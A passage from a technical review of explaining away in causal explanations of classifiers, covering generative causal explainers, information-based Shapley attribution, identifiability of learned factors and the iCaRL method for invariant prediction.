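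To measure how strongly a factor affects the label, we should use Janzing and colleagues' measure, because a score of zero for XOR is plainly wrong for that purpose. The explainer is instead meant to find a group of factors that determines the label on its own. The original α in the XOR example doesn't determine the label on its own, so a score of zero is reasonable for the explainer.

### Dependence among the causal factors

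I(α;Y) contains no reward for dependence between α and β, but the causal factors can still depend on one another given the label. The total correlation formula from the previous section, applied to the causal factors alone, gives

Σ I(αi;Y) = I(α;Y) − TC(α|Y)

The separate scores add up to I(α;Y) minus the explaining-away dependence among the causal factors. Fixing the other factors while scoring each one adds the dependence instead. With two causal factors and no noncausal ones, the scores then add up to I(α;Y) plus the dependence.

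O'Shaughnessy and colleagues saw a reason to reward the dependence, since their causal diagram implies it, but they doubted that learned factors would show it. Whether or not they were right, the XOR example gives a more practical reason to leave the dependence between α and β out of the score, because rewarding it can mean rewarding a β that affects the label.

They were more positive about interactions among the causal factors themselves. The extra term in equation 1 is large when the other causal factors give a lot of information about the label once we know αi. They thought this was good to encourage, but suggested that scoring the factors separately might make them easier to visualise.

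### Two simple classifiers

To see how the measures behave, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues simulated points in a plane, drawing the two coordinates from independent normal distributions. Each learned factor moves a generated point along one direction, which training determines.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' first classifier has a single straight boundary, and the probability of class 1 rises as a point crosses it. With one causal and one noncausal factor, all four measures are highest when α moves points straight across the boundary and β moves them along it. They also proved that these directions are the best for the full objective when it uses I(α;Y) and a particular smooth classifier.

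The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because there is only one causal factor. An average over causal factors is then the same as the joint score, so the four measures reduce to two. These two differ only by the dependence between α and β, which is zero when β runs along the boundary.

The second classifier gives a high probability to class 1 only if both coordinates are positive. This time there are two causal factors and no noncausal ones. Every measure except the average of I(αi;Y) is highest when both factors move points in the same diagonal direction, not when each factor controls one coordinate, as we might expect.

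To see why, suppose the boundaries are perfectly sharp and the decoder adds no noise. We can then calculate the scores exactly, in bits:

| | One factor per coordinate | Both factors on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| I(α;Y), factors together | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Average of I(αi;Y) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Average with the other factor fixed | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Dependence, I(α1;α2\|Y) | 0.19 | 0.44 |

When each factor controls one coordinate, a quarter of the points fall in class 1. When both factors lie on the diagonal, every generated point lies on a single line, and its class depends only on whether α1 + α2 is positive. Half the points then fall in class 1, so there is more uncertainty about the label for the factors to remove, and I(α;Y) rises to a full bit. (With no noncausal factors, I(α;Y|β) is the same as I(α;Y).)

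The dependence more than doubles because the two factors now substitute for each other. If a point is in class 1 and α1 is very negative, α2 must be large. Only the average of I(αi;Y) falls, since it leaves out this dependence.

The diagonal solution is a poor explanation because its two factors do the same thing and its points lie on a line, while the real data form a round cloud. The data term, D, corrects both faults. As O'Shaughnessy and colleagues increased λ, the two directions moved apart, towards a right angle.

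So although I(α;Y) doesn't reward dependence between α and β, it can favour a solution with more dependence among the causal factors. Both λ and the classifier will then affect how much dependence the trained factors show.

### Digits and clothes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then tried the explainer on a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Their procedure selected one causal factor and seven noncausal ones. Changing the causal factor turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the label, while changing the others altered the thickness or slant of the strokes but not the label.

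A second network sorted 1s, 4s and 9s, and the explainer used two causal factors and two noncausal ones. Increasing the first causal factor extended the left branch of a 4 until it closed the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that methods that highlight important pixels can't distinguish a digit's shape from its style, because both involve the same pixels.

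They ran their tests on a network that sorts Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. With two causal and four noncausal factors, information flow to Y was large from the causal factors and small from the others. They also encoded real pictures, replaced one factor at a time with a random value, and ran the classifier again. Its accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a causal factor but hardly changed when they replaced a noncausal one.

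The replacement test is better evidence about β than the flow is. In the XOR example, the flow from β alone is zero, even though changing β always changes the label. Replacing β while holding α fixed would reveal this effect.

One reviewer noticed that, of the two causal factors, the one with the higher flow reduced accuracy less when it was replaced. This could be because a single factor's flow leaves out anything the factor contributes only in combination with others.

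O'Shaughnessy and colleagues plotted the explaining-away dependence for the simulated classifier with two conditions. They reported no such measurement for the image classifiers, but one of their Fashion-MNIST figures limits how large the dependence between the two groups, α and β, can be. They give I(α;Y) as 1.03 nats (about 1.49 bits), and a label with three classes can hold at most 1.58 bits. Once α is known, β can therefore add at most about 0.10 bits of information about the label. The dependence between α and β given Y is part of that amount, so it is also at most about 0.10 bits.

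O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used the same figure to show that α alone can predict the classifier's output at least 95% of the time. They estimated the figure from samples, so both conclusions are only as accurate as that estimate.

This limit doesn't apply to dependence between the two causal factors. We could measure that dependence by subtracting their separate flows from the joint 1.49 bits, but the paper doesn't include this calculation. We therefore know that the explainer left little dependence between α and β on these pictures, but not whether the two causal factors explain each other away.

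### The replication

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), four students at the University of Amsterdam, rebuilt the explainer for a course on fairness and transparency in AI. They report in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'* that the published code did not run when they began, so they wrote their own from the original paper's description.

The replicators' results on the digits and clothes were close to the originals. They also ran the replacement test on the digit classifiers, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had not done, and concluded that the method separates causal from noncausal factors. Like the original paper, the replication reports flow and accuracy but not dependence given the label.

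The students found the procedure for choosing K, L and λ vague, and had to decide for themselves what counted as levelling off. For the 3s and 8s, they ended up with one causal factor, nine noncausal factors and a λ of 0.001, where the original had seven noncausal factors and a λ of 0.05. The explanations were not noticeably different, which suggests that the separation doesn't depend on the exact settings, at least for one simple classifier.

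The explainer took 34 minutes to train, compared with about five for an ordinary variational autoencoder and about one for the classifier for 3s and 8s. To estimate I(α;Y) at each training step, the explainer draws 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each of them, and passes all 2,500 resulting images through the classifier.

The explainer failed on text. The students trained a classifier that told positive film reviews from negative ones with 84% accuracy, and a separate model to generate reviews from 32 factors. Training the generator alone took more than five hours. They then tried to adjust the generator so that some factors would control the classifier's output, but no version kept improving at this for more than three passes through the data. Verhoeven and colleagues doubt that the current method will work beyond small datasets and simple classifiers. They could not tell how much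 of the failure came from the explainer and how much from the known difficulties of generating text with this kind of model.

### Explainers that allow dependent factors

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that future work could relax the independence of the causal factors. They expected their sampling method to still work, but thought it would be harder to learn factors that influence one another.

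Dependence would also change equation 3. Since I(α;β) is no longer zero, it becomes

I(α;Y|β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y) − I(α;β)

Fixing β can now lower α's score as well as raise it. *MCIR* (2026), a method for scoring the observed features of an input, uses this. In one of its tests, two features share a hidden cause, but only the first affects the outcome. The second looks informative, but its score falls when we fix the first. According to the paper, the method can't recover the hidden cause or identify causal effects.

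When something influences both the factors and the output, mutual information no longer equals information flow. *OrphicX* (2022) explains classifiers of graphs, such as networks of linked web pages, where node attributes can distort the measured influence in this way. It still measures information flow, but uses backdoor adjustment, a standard correction for confounding, to calculate it.

Other recent explainers start from concepts that people can name and model the causal links between them. *DiConStruct* (2024) trains a second model to imitate a classifier's score, using a causal diagram that contains both the concepts and the score. This model represents the joint distribution of concepts and score, and therefore how the concepts depend on one another given the score. Fixing the score is closer to fixing the exact probability than to fixing the label, and the dependence can be much stronger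 than it is given the label.

*Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (Taylor-Melanson, 2024) also uses handwritten digits, but from a dataset whose attributes are already named and causally related. The method changes an attribute, generates the digit that would have resulted, and calculates how much each attribute matters to the classifier. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds a causal diagram into the classifier itself. It finds the diagram using data and background knowledge, then predicts each concept from the concepts that directly influence it.

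These methods avoid the difficulty that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues pointed out, because they don't have to discover unnamed factors and the links between them at the same time. Causal representation learning aims to do both, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) connects it to older statistical work on correlated factors.

Some explainers have no set of independent causal factors. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one named concept at a time from an image and records how the classifier's scores change. Because the rest of the image stays in place, this method is closer to the measures that fix the other factors, and it can detect a concept that matters only in combination with others.

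*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces α with the predicted class. Its model removes the class information from an image's representation, leaving a remainder for things like handwriting style, and can then add a different class. The remainder is meant to have the same distribution in every class. Once we fix the class, it doesn't vary, so it can't have an explaining-away dependence with the remainder.

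Explainers that work on pixels still usually assume independence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) assumes that no pixel causally influences another, and describes this assumption as standard in tools that explain a classifier without looking inside it. The assumption is weaker than the one behind equation 3, because pixels that don't influence each other can still be correlated through the object they depict.

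## How should credit for a label be divided among factors, and what does naming one factor say about the others?

People who use an explainer often want one number for each factor, such as how much of the label is due to colour and how much to lighting. One way to get these numbers is to measure how much each factor reveals about the label by itself. If two independent factors become dependent given the label, these numbers add up to less than the factors reveal together.

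For the two coins and the bell, the separate scores of 0.311 bits add up to about 0.19 bits less than the joint score of 0.811 bits. This gap equals the explaining-away dependence. Scoring each coin with the other fixed gives a total that exceeds the joint score by the same amount.

### The Shapley share

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount by which the earnings rise when that member joins, if the members join one at a time in a random order. This is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a member who never adds anything gets nothing.

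Here the team members are factors and the earnings are bits of information about the label. Two factors can arrive in only two orders. If z1 comes first it adds I(z1;Y), and if it comes second it adds I(z1;Y|z2), so its share is

½ I(z1;Y) + ½ I(z1;Y|z2)

For independent factors, I(z1;Y|z2) equals I(z1;Y) + I(z1;z2|Y). Substituting this gives

share of z1 = I(z1;Y) + ½ I(z1;z2|Y)

Each factor's share is the information it gives about the label on its own, plus half of the explaining-away dependence. Each coin's share is therefore about 0.406 bits, and the two shares add up to 0.811 bits. With XOR, each bit gives no information about the label on its own, but its share is 0.5 bits.

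The dependence is split equally between the factors even when one tells us more about the label than the other. If the second coin lands heads only a quarter of the time, the first coin alone gives 0.549 bits about the label and the second gives 0.204. The dependence is 0.201 bits, and adding half of it to each coin's amount gives shares of 0.649 and 0.305 bits.

With more than two factors, each factor's share is the information it gives about the label on its own, plus its dependence, given the label, on the factors added before it, averaged over all orders of adding them. Summed over the factors, these dependence terms equal the total correlation given the label. For example, suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of three fair binary factors are 1. Only the last factor added gives any information about the label, and it gives one bit. Each factor comes last in a third of the orders,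 so each gets a third of a bit.

### SAGE and its successors

Information-based Shapley scores for machine learning usually trace back to *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). Its method, SAGE, hides some of a model's input features, averages the model's predictions over the values those features could have, and records how much worse the predictions become. It then applies Shapley's rule to the losses. Covert and colleagues proved that if the model gives the true class probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy (the usual training penalty for classifiers), a set of features is worth exactly its mutual information with the label. The formula for two factors is a special case of the SAGE formula.

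The generative causal explainer meets the condition about true probabilities automatically, because it draws Y from the classifier's own probabilities. Independence also removes a practical problem with SAGE, which saves time by filling in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. This shortcut can create impossible combinations when features are correlated, but it changes nothing when the factors are independent.

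Covert and colleagues tested whether the scores of the features in a set predict how well a model performs when retrained on that set alone. They used several thousand feature sets from each of five datasets. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.967 for scores that assess each feature alone. On breast cancer data, the separate scores did slightly better, at 0.872 against 0.861. Ignoring what features contribute jointly therefore did little harm on these data, although it would fail badly on XOR.

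Half a year before SAGE, *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) had already divided mutual information in this way, using a generalised Shapley rule that also credits a pair of factors for anything the pair reveals beyond what its members account for. For XOR, the rule gives zero to each input and one bit to the pair. This is more informative than giving each input half a bit, because it shows that neither input is any use alone.

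The pair's credit differs from the explaining-away dependence. For AND, Ay and colleagues give each input bit 0.406 bits and the pair nothing, even though the dependence is 0.189 bits, because the pairwise relationships among the three variables are enough to reconstruct the whole table. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies a broader family of rules for dividing information, so the equal split is one of several options.

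A single score per factor can also hide whether the factors are informative separately or only together. Suppose a classifier names an object's colour in bright light ("red" or "blue") and its shape in dim light ("round" or "square"), with all combinations of light, colour and shape equally likely. Colour and shape each get half a bit of credit, as the two input bits do in XOR. But here each factor provides its half bit on its own, and there is no explaining-away dependence between colour and shape given the label.

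König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, address this problem by splitting each feature's score into parts. In their example, a house's longitude and latitude predict little of its price separately but much of it together. Their method fits a model that can only add up the features' separate effects, and counts whatever that model misses as interaction. It also separates out the effect of correlation between the features, which can cancel the interaction and make it look absent.

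König and colleagues measure predictive power by squared error. They prove that if two independent factors add up to produce the outcome, the factors' separate scores account for all of their joint predictive power. With two dice, for example, each die accounts for exactly half the variance of the total, even though the dice share about 1.90 bits of information once the total is known. So a large dependence in bits doesn't show that one factor changes the effect of the other.

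Other researchers have extended SAGE to new settings. *iSAGE* (2023) updates the scores as new data arrive, and *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) divides up the uncertainty of a single prediction. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) scores each feature by how much it changes the total correlation among a model's several outputs.

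*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that Shapley scores can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. This problem doesn't arise when the factors are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that Shapley's fairness conditions don't make the scores a reliable way to choose which features to keep.

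### When a feature is itself a common effect

Explaining away can also distort Shapley scores. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how this happens when one feature is a common effect of another feature and the prediction target.

In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose:

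glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and it is independent of carbohydrate intake at breakfast. If the reading is 135, the equations give a probability of diabetes of about 66% for a patient whose carbohydrate intake was 60, but less than 2% for one whose intake was 90, because the larger breakfast explains the reading.

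This prediction is correct, but it gives carbohydrates a misleading Shapley score. The score is the average of the effect of carbohydrates alone, which is zero, and their effect once glucose is known, when a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. The score is therefore negative for large breakfasts, and someone could misread this as a big breakfast protecting against diabetes.

In a second simulated example, the error reverses the sign of a real effect. A high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both a high BMI and diabetes raise blood glucose and average blood sugar. Taken alone, a high BMI correctly counts towards diabetes. Once the two blood measurements are known, BMI adds little further evidence for diabetes, and a high BMI offers another explanation for high readings, so BMI's overall Shapley score is negative.

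To see how general the problem is, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features each. They compared one feature's coefficient before and after adding a second feature to the regression. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, adding it usually changed the coefficient substantially.

They also used measurements of eight proteins in cells, with PKA as the target. High levels of another protein, PKC, went with slightly higher PKA when they considered PKC alone, but its Shapley scores were mixed or negative. This fits their account, because PKC connects to PKA through several common effects. But they calculated the scores on samples from a model they had fitted to the data using a published causal diagram, so the result depends on that diagram.

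Their remedy is to set the other features instead of observing them. If S is the set of other features, the contribution of feature X is

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the expected value of Y. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same. Setting a patient's glucose to 135 cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so the reading is no longer evidence about either. Carbohydrates then score zero. Glucose still gets credit for what it reveals once we know about breakfast, because allowing for breakfast makes the reading more informative. With this change, BMI and PKC get positive scores again.

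This correction requires a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and the scores no longer add up to the total. It is also slow, since it fits two models for every feature and every set of other features. In the linear simulations, an algorithm inferred the diagram from the data, but Martin and Haufe say constructing one often takes expert knowledge. They also say the method doesn't suit raw images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next. A model would first have to learn meaningful factors.

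### Why independent causes are safe to fix

The Shapley share of a latent factor also depends on fixing other factors, but it doesn't have the same fault, because all the factors are causes of the classifier's label. Fixing glucose is a problem because diabetes affects it. Neither the label nor the object's colour affects the lighting in a photograph, so fixing the lighting creates no new connection between colour and the label. It only shows how colour affects the label in that light.

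Martin and Haufe prove that observing the other features gives the same score as setting them if no open path runs from those features, back through their causes, to the label or the feature under study. Independent factors with no causes of their own meet this condition. The half bit that each factor gets in XOR is therefore a real effect, since flipping either bit changes the label. By contrast, changing a patient's breakfast would not change whether the patient has diabetes.

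The error would return if we added an effect to the list of causes. Suppose we are explaining a classifier that detects red objects, and we include among the causes the output of a second classifier that detects red squares. If the second classifier outputs "no", a square object can't be red, so shape would get credit for the first classifier's label, which it doesn't influence.

The same dependence can help decide what information to collect. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, study decisions such as loan applications, where applicants provide information gradually. They prove that a feature related to the outcome only through a common effect gives no information about the outcome until someone observes that effect or one of its consequences. Their method uses this result to choose which feature to ask for next.

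### What a reader should infer

Suppose someone reads that a painting sold and has historical value. How likely the painting is to be beautiful then depends on how the two qualities combine to affect the chance of a sale. The table shows three auctions. In each, as before, 30% of paintings are beautiful and 30% have historical value, and the two qualities are independent. The first three columns of numbers give the chance of a sale.

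| | Neither quality | One | Both | P(beautiful), sold | P(beautiful), sold with historical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Each doubles the chance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Each needs the other | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

As with the spam filters, the same explanation, "it has historical value", should lower the estimate of beauty in the first auction, leave it unchanged in the second and raise it in the third.

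Adding Shapley scores wouldn't help the reader choose between OR and AND, because both give each factor 0.406 bits. But if the label is 1 under OR, learning that one factor is present lowers the probability of the other from 2/3 to 1/2. Under AND, a label of 1 already means both are present, so learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Mutual information is never negative, so it can't show whether learning about one factor should raise or lower the probability of the other.

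An explanation that names factors therefore also needs to describe how they combine. For two factors, a phrase such as "either would have been enough" may suffice. Alternatively, the explanation can give the probability of the label with neither factor, with each one alone, and with both.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition of explanation that makes this requirement explicit. What counts as an explanation depends on which situations the listener considers possible, and the named causes must be enough to produce the outcome in all of them. In one of their examples, arsonists drop matches in a dry forest. In some situations one match is enough to burn it down, and in another it takes two. A listener who knows that it took two can infer an accomplice from hearing that one arsonist dropped a match, but a listener who knows that one was enough cannot.

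### How much people and language models discount

People who know how causes combine may still adjust their beliefs by the wrong amount. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Morris and Larrick asked people to read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. The participants knew there was a 50% chance that the author had chosen which side to take. Otherwise, the author was assigned to write for or against Castro, with equal probability.

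Suppose half of all authors favour Castro, and authors who have a choice always write what they believe. A pro-Castro essay should then raise the probability that its author favours Castro to 75%, and learning that the essay was assigned should bring it back to 50%. Participants' belief that the author favoured Castro fell significantly when they learned about the assignment.

In the wider research that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people usually change their estimates in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, and sometimes they don't discount at all. Time pressure doesn't seem to be the reason. These errors seem more common when people read a description of the probabilities than when they learn them from a series of cases. Most explanations of a classifier are descriptions, so showing readers examples of its decisions might help.

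Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the same 11 questions that 48 New York University undergraduates had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question involved two independent causes, either of which could produce an effect, in a story about the weather, the economy or society. Both the students and the models answered with probabilities from 0 to 100.

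The researchers measured explaining away as the drop in the estimated probability of one cause, given the effect, when the other cause was present rather than absent. A score of zero means no explaining away. The students scored about 0.1, and most of the models scored much higher. Students also tended to treat the two causes as related before they knew anything about the effect, while most models correctly treated them as independent.

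Dettki and colleagues then replaced the meaningful names with random strings of characters, or added irrelevant text. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers under all eight combinations of conditions. The models are no longer current. The students also never saw the altered versions, so we can't tell whether people would have been equally distracted.

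The students' low score doesn't necessarily mean they made mistakes, because the stories gave no probabilities and so the questions had no single correct answer. A noisy-OR model fitted to the answers suggested that students made more allowance than most language models did for causes the story didn't mention.

Such causes can greatly lower the correct score. Suppose the two causes are each present half the time and each produces the effect 80% of the time. If nothing else can produce the effect, the correct score is about 0.45. If other causes produce it half the time, the correct score falls to about 0.12, close to what the students gave. Readers of an explanation face the same uncertainty unless it includes the rate at which the classifier gives the label when none of the named factors is present.

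## If a representation has recovered the true factors, must it show the dependence?

A representation must show the dependence if it has recovered the true factors exactly. It has recovered them when it contains all of them, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one separately. For example, it might put lighting before colour, or encode brightness on a scale that compresses the dark values. Neither change affects how many bits the factors share once we know the label.

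Order makes no difference because I(z1;z2|Y) equals I(z2;z1|Y). For the rescaling, write the learned factors as u1 = f1(z1) and u2 = f2(z2), where f1 and f2 are invertible. Calculating one number from another can't create information, so

I(u1;u2|Y) ≤ I(z1;z2|Y)

We can also calculate z1 from u1 and z2 from u2, which gives the reverse inequality, so the two quantities are equal. The argument works within each class as well as on average, and it extends to the total correlation among any number of factors.

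However, the sign of the dependence can change. If the learned factor for historical value is reversed, so that higher numbers mean less historical value, its negative dependence with beauty becomes positive. For two-valued factors, reversing one turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, so the first spam filter's odds ratio of 0.14 would become about 7.1. We can therefore interpret the sign only if we know the direction of each learned factor.

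Real models also make errors. If each learned factor equals a rescaled true factor plus its own independent noise, the dependence given the label can only shrink, and it can shrink quickly. In the example of the two coins and the bell, the coins share 0.19 bits given the label. If each learned factor has the wrong value for its coin 10% of the time, the learned factors share only about 0.05 bits. The noise must be independent for this to hold, because a blur that distorts two learned factors at once could add its own dependence.

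The true factors may also be dependent before we fix the label. In that case, as *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) points out, each part of even a perfectly separated representation carries information about other factors. Rescaling the factors changes neither I(z1;z2) nor I(z1;z2|Y), so fixing the label raises or lowers the mutual information between the learned factors by the same amount as between the true ones.

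### What a missing or present pattern tells us

A lack of dependence between learned factors given the label counts against recovery only if we know that the true factors are dependent given the label. Two independent factors that both influence a two-class label must be dependent within at least one class, so a model whose learned factors are independent within both classes has not recovered them. But for the classifier that outputs "bright red", "bright blue", "dim red" or "dim blue", colour and lighting are independent given the label, and a model that recovered them would show no dependence either.

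Finding the pattern proves much less, because the two-class result applies to any independent factors that affect the label, even meaningless mixtures.

A representation that mixes the true factors can show the maximum dependence even when the factors themselves have none. In the XOR example, describing the inputs differently removed a full bit of dependence. If the new factors are the true ones, a model that mixes them back into the original bits restores that dependence.

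This limits what we can infer from the pattern about the generative causal explainer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues aimed only to separate the factors that affect the classifier's output from those that don't, not to match learned factors one-to-one with meaningful ones. If their learned factors lack the pattern, the explainer has not failed at its task.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) derives a different sign of a good representation. If no learned factor influences another, every combination of their values must be possible. This holds even if a hidden common cause makes some combinations rarer, provided it doesn't rule any out. The check has to cover all inputs, since looking only at those with one label can remove combinations. For example, no sold painting lacks both beauty and historical value, even though these are the true factors.

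### Using the dependence to find causes

In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) used explaining away to decide which learned factors cause Y. Their Y is the quantity a model has to predict, such as the true class of a photograph, so a factor can be either a cause or an effect of it.

Lu and colleagues wanted predictions that still work when conditions change. If most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a classifier may learn to rely on the background and fail on a cow at the beach. The link between background and animal varies between collections of photographs, while the link between the animal's shape and its class doesn't. They call each collection an environment, written E, and reasoned that a classifier using only the direct causes of Y should work in a new environment.

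Their method, iCaRL, has three phases. It first learns the factors with a model called NF-iVAE, a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on Y and E. (The prior is the distribution that the model expects the factors to follow.) An earlier model, iVAE, from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), also uses such a prior but requires the factors to be independent once Y and E are known, which rules out explaining away. NF-iVAE drops this requirement. Its prior is proportional to

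Q(z) exp[T(z) · λ(Y,E)]

Q(z) is a fixed function of the factors. T(z) is a list of quantities computed from them, and λ(Y,E) gives each quantity a weight that can change with Y and E. In the experiments, the list includes each factor's value and its square. The rest of the list is the output of a neural network that takes all the factors as input together, which lets the prior represent dependence between them.

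In the second phase, iCaRL tests every pair of learned factors for dependence, with and without fixing Y. If the dependence grows once Y is fixed, as it usually does for two causes of a common effect, iCaRL classifies both factors as direct causes of Y.

The third phase trains a predictor on the accepted factors alone. For an input from a new environment, iCaRL searches for the factor values that let its decoder best reproduce that input, then passes the values of the accepted factors to the predictor.

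### What the guarantee requires

Lu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, NF-iVAE recovers the true factors up to order and rescaling. They assumed that different factor values produce different inputs, and that the mapping from factors to inputs is the same in every environment. They also assumed that the true prior has the form above and that, for each factor, T(z) includes at least two quantities that depend on that factor alone. Their causal diagram excludes hidden common causes of the factors, the inputs, Y and E.

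The most demanding condition is that the data must be varied enough. If T(z) contains k quantities, the data must include at least k + 1 distinct combinations of Y and E, and the weights must vary across them in k independent ways. Environments aren't necessary if Y alone takes enough values.

This number is hard to reach with few classes. Lu and colleagues used ten factors for a set of coloured digit images. The values and squares give 20 quantities and the neural network gives 45, so the theorem requires 66 combinations, one more than their total. The training data had two classes and two environments, which give only four combinations, so the theorem doesn't cover that experiment.

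The proof also relies on the neural network's output being piecewise linear, which means it can't contain an exact product such as z1 × z2. But if the factors follow a normal distribution whose correlation varies freely with Y and E, the prior must include that product, and rotated factors fit the data just as well as the true ones. A large network can approximate the product as closely as we like, so in practice a finite sample may not be enough to distinguish the true factors from a mixture of them, even where the theorem applies.

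*Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models* (2024) describes a related difficulty. If part of one factor's influence on another is the same in every environment, the decoder can absorb that part, and a different set of factors then generates the same data. To guarantee recovery, the paper assumes that no part of the influence is constant across environments.

### The experiments with one cause and with two

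In their first experiment, Lu and colleagues generated data from a chain in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. A random neural network turned X1 and X2 into ten observed numbers, and each method had to predict Y from them. Only the noise in X2 differed between environments. Its standard deviation was 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in testing, so any method that relied on X2 would fail. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), an earlier method, looks for a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment. The table gives mean squared errors over ten runs, with standard deviations for the test errors.

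| | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 220.79 ± 229.97 |
| IRM | 0.08 | 149.60 ± 104.85 |
| iCaRL | 0.29 | 28.16 ± 2.54 |
| iCaRL with a plain variational autoencoder | 0.26 | 1,174.96 ± 1,385.81 |

Replacing NF-iVAE with a plain variational autoencoder raised the test error from about 28 to about 1,175, although the spread was larger than the average. Lu and colleagues report that the second phase then usually accepted either all the learned factors or none, because each mixed X1 with X2. This fits the finding in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) that data can determine a plain variational autoencoder's factors only up to rotation or reflection.

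The comparison is good evidence that unmixed factors matter, but it is not a test of explaining away. Y has only one true cause here, so there is no pair of causes to find, which is why Lu and colleagues left the neural network out of the prior. They also set the noise in Y to zero, which makes Y equal to X1. Once we know Y, X1 can't vary, so it can't depend on anything.

An error of 28 is also much worse than always guessing Y's average, which would give an error of about 1 because Y has a variance of 1. When the ten observed numbers were a linear function of X1 and X2, ordinary training and IRM had test errors of 0.00, while iCaRL's was 1.01, no better than guessing the average. Lu and colleagues suggest that the unknown rescaling of the factors had turned a linear problem into a harder, nonlinear one.

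A separate experiment gave Y two causes. It had four environments with 1,000 samples each, and another random network turned the two causes into ten observed numbers. NF-iVAE recovered the causes up to order and rescaling, but a plain variational autoencoder, iVAE and ICE-BeeM did not. ICE-BeeM allows some dependence between factors, but not in the part of the prior that changes with Y and E.

This is the more relevant experiment because the true factors are dependent once Y is known, and only the model that allowed for this dependence recovered them. But the task was only to recover the factors, and Lu and colleagues don't report whether the pairwise test then identified both factors as causes.

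iCaRL was also tested on images of coloured digits, where the task was to tell digits below five from the rest and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in testing. Ordinary training scored 10.45% on the test images, IRM 62.75% and iCaRL 68.75%. A classifier given the digits without colour scored 71.36%, and the label errors limit any method that ignores colour to 75%. On images of clothes coloured the same way, iCaRL scored 73.61%.

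Changing a digit factor that iCaRL had identified as a cause altered the digit's shape but not its colour, while changing one it had ruled out altered only the colour. On VLCS, a set of 10,729 photographs from four sources, iCaRL averaged 81.8% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the best of the other methods.

These scores measure the whole method. Lu and colleagues didn't replace the pairwise test with another way of choosing factors in any of the comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the test. They presented the method again in *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and repeated in the abstract their claims that the method identifies the factors and discovers all the direct causes.

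### When the test picks the wrong factors

A factor can pass the pairwise test even if it has no effect on Y. In the auction where either quality is enough for a sale, suppose 90% of paintings with historical value have ornate frames, compared with 10% of paintings without it, and buyers ignore the frames. Among all paintings, 30% are beautiful, whatever the frame. Among sold paintings, 35% of those with ornate frames are beautiful, compared with 90% of those with plain frames. An ornate frame makes historical value more likely, which explains away beauty as the reason for the sale.

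The test would therefore accept the frame as a direct cause of the sale. Lu and colleagues state that only two causes can become more dependent when Y is fixed, but their diagram allows factors like the frame, which relate to Y only through one of its causes. A predictor that used frames could fail where framing habits differed, which is the kind of failure iCaRL is meant to prevent.

Standard algorithms for discovering causal diagrams would catch this error. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, explain that these algorithms start by connecting every pair of variables, then remove the connection between any two that are independent given some set of the others. Frame and sale are independent given historical value, so the algorithm would remove the connection between them before it used explaining away to determine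 the direction of the remaining arrows.

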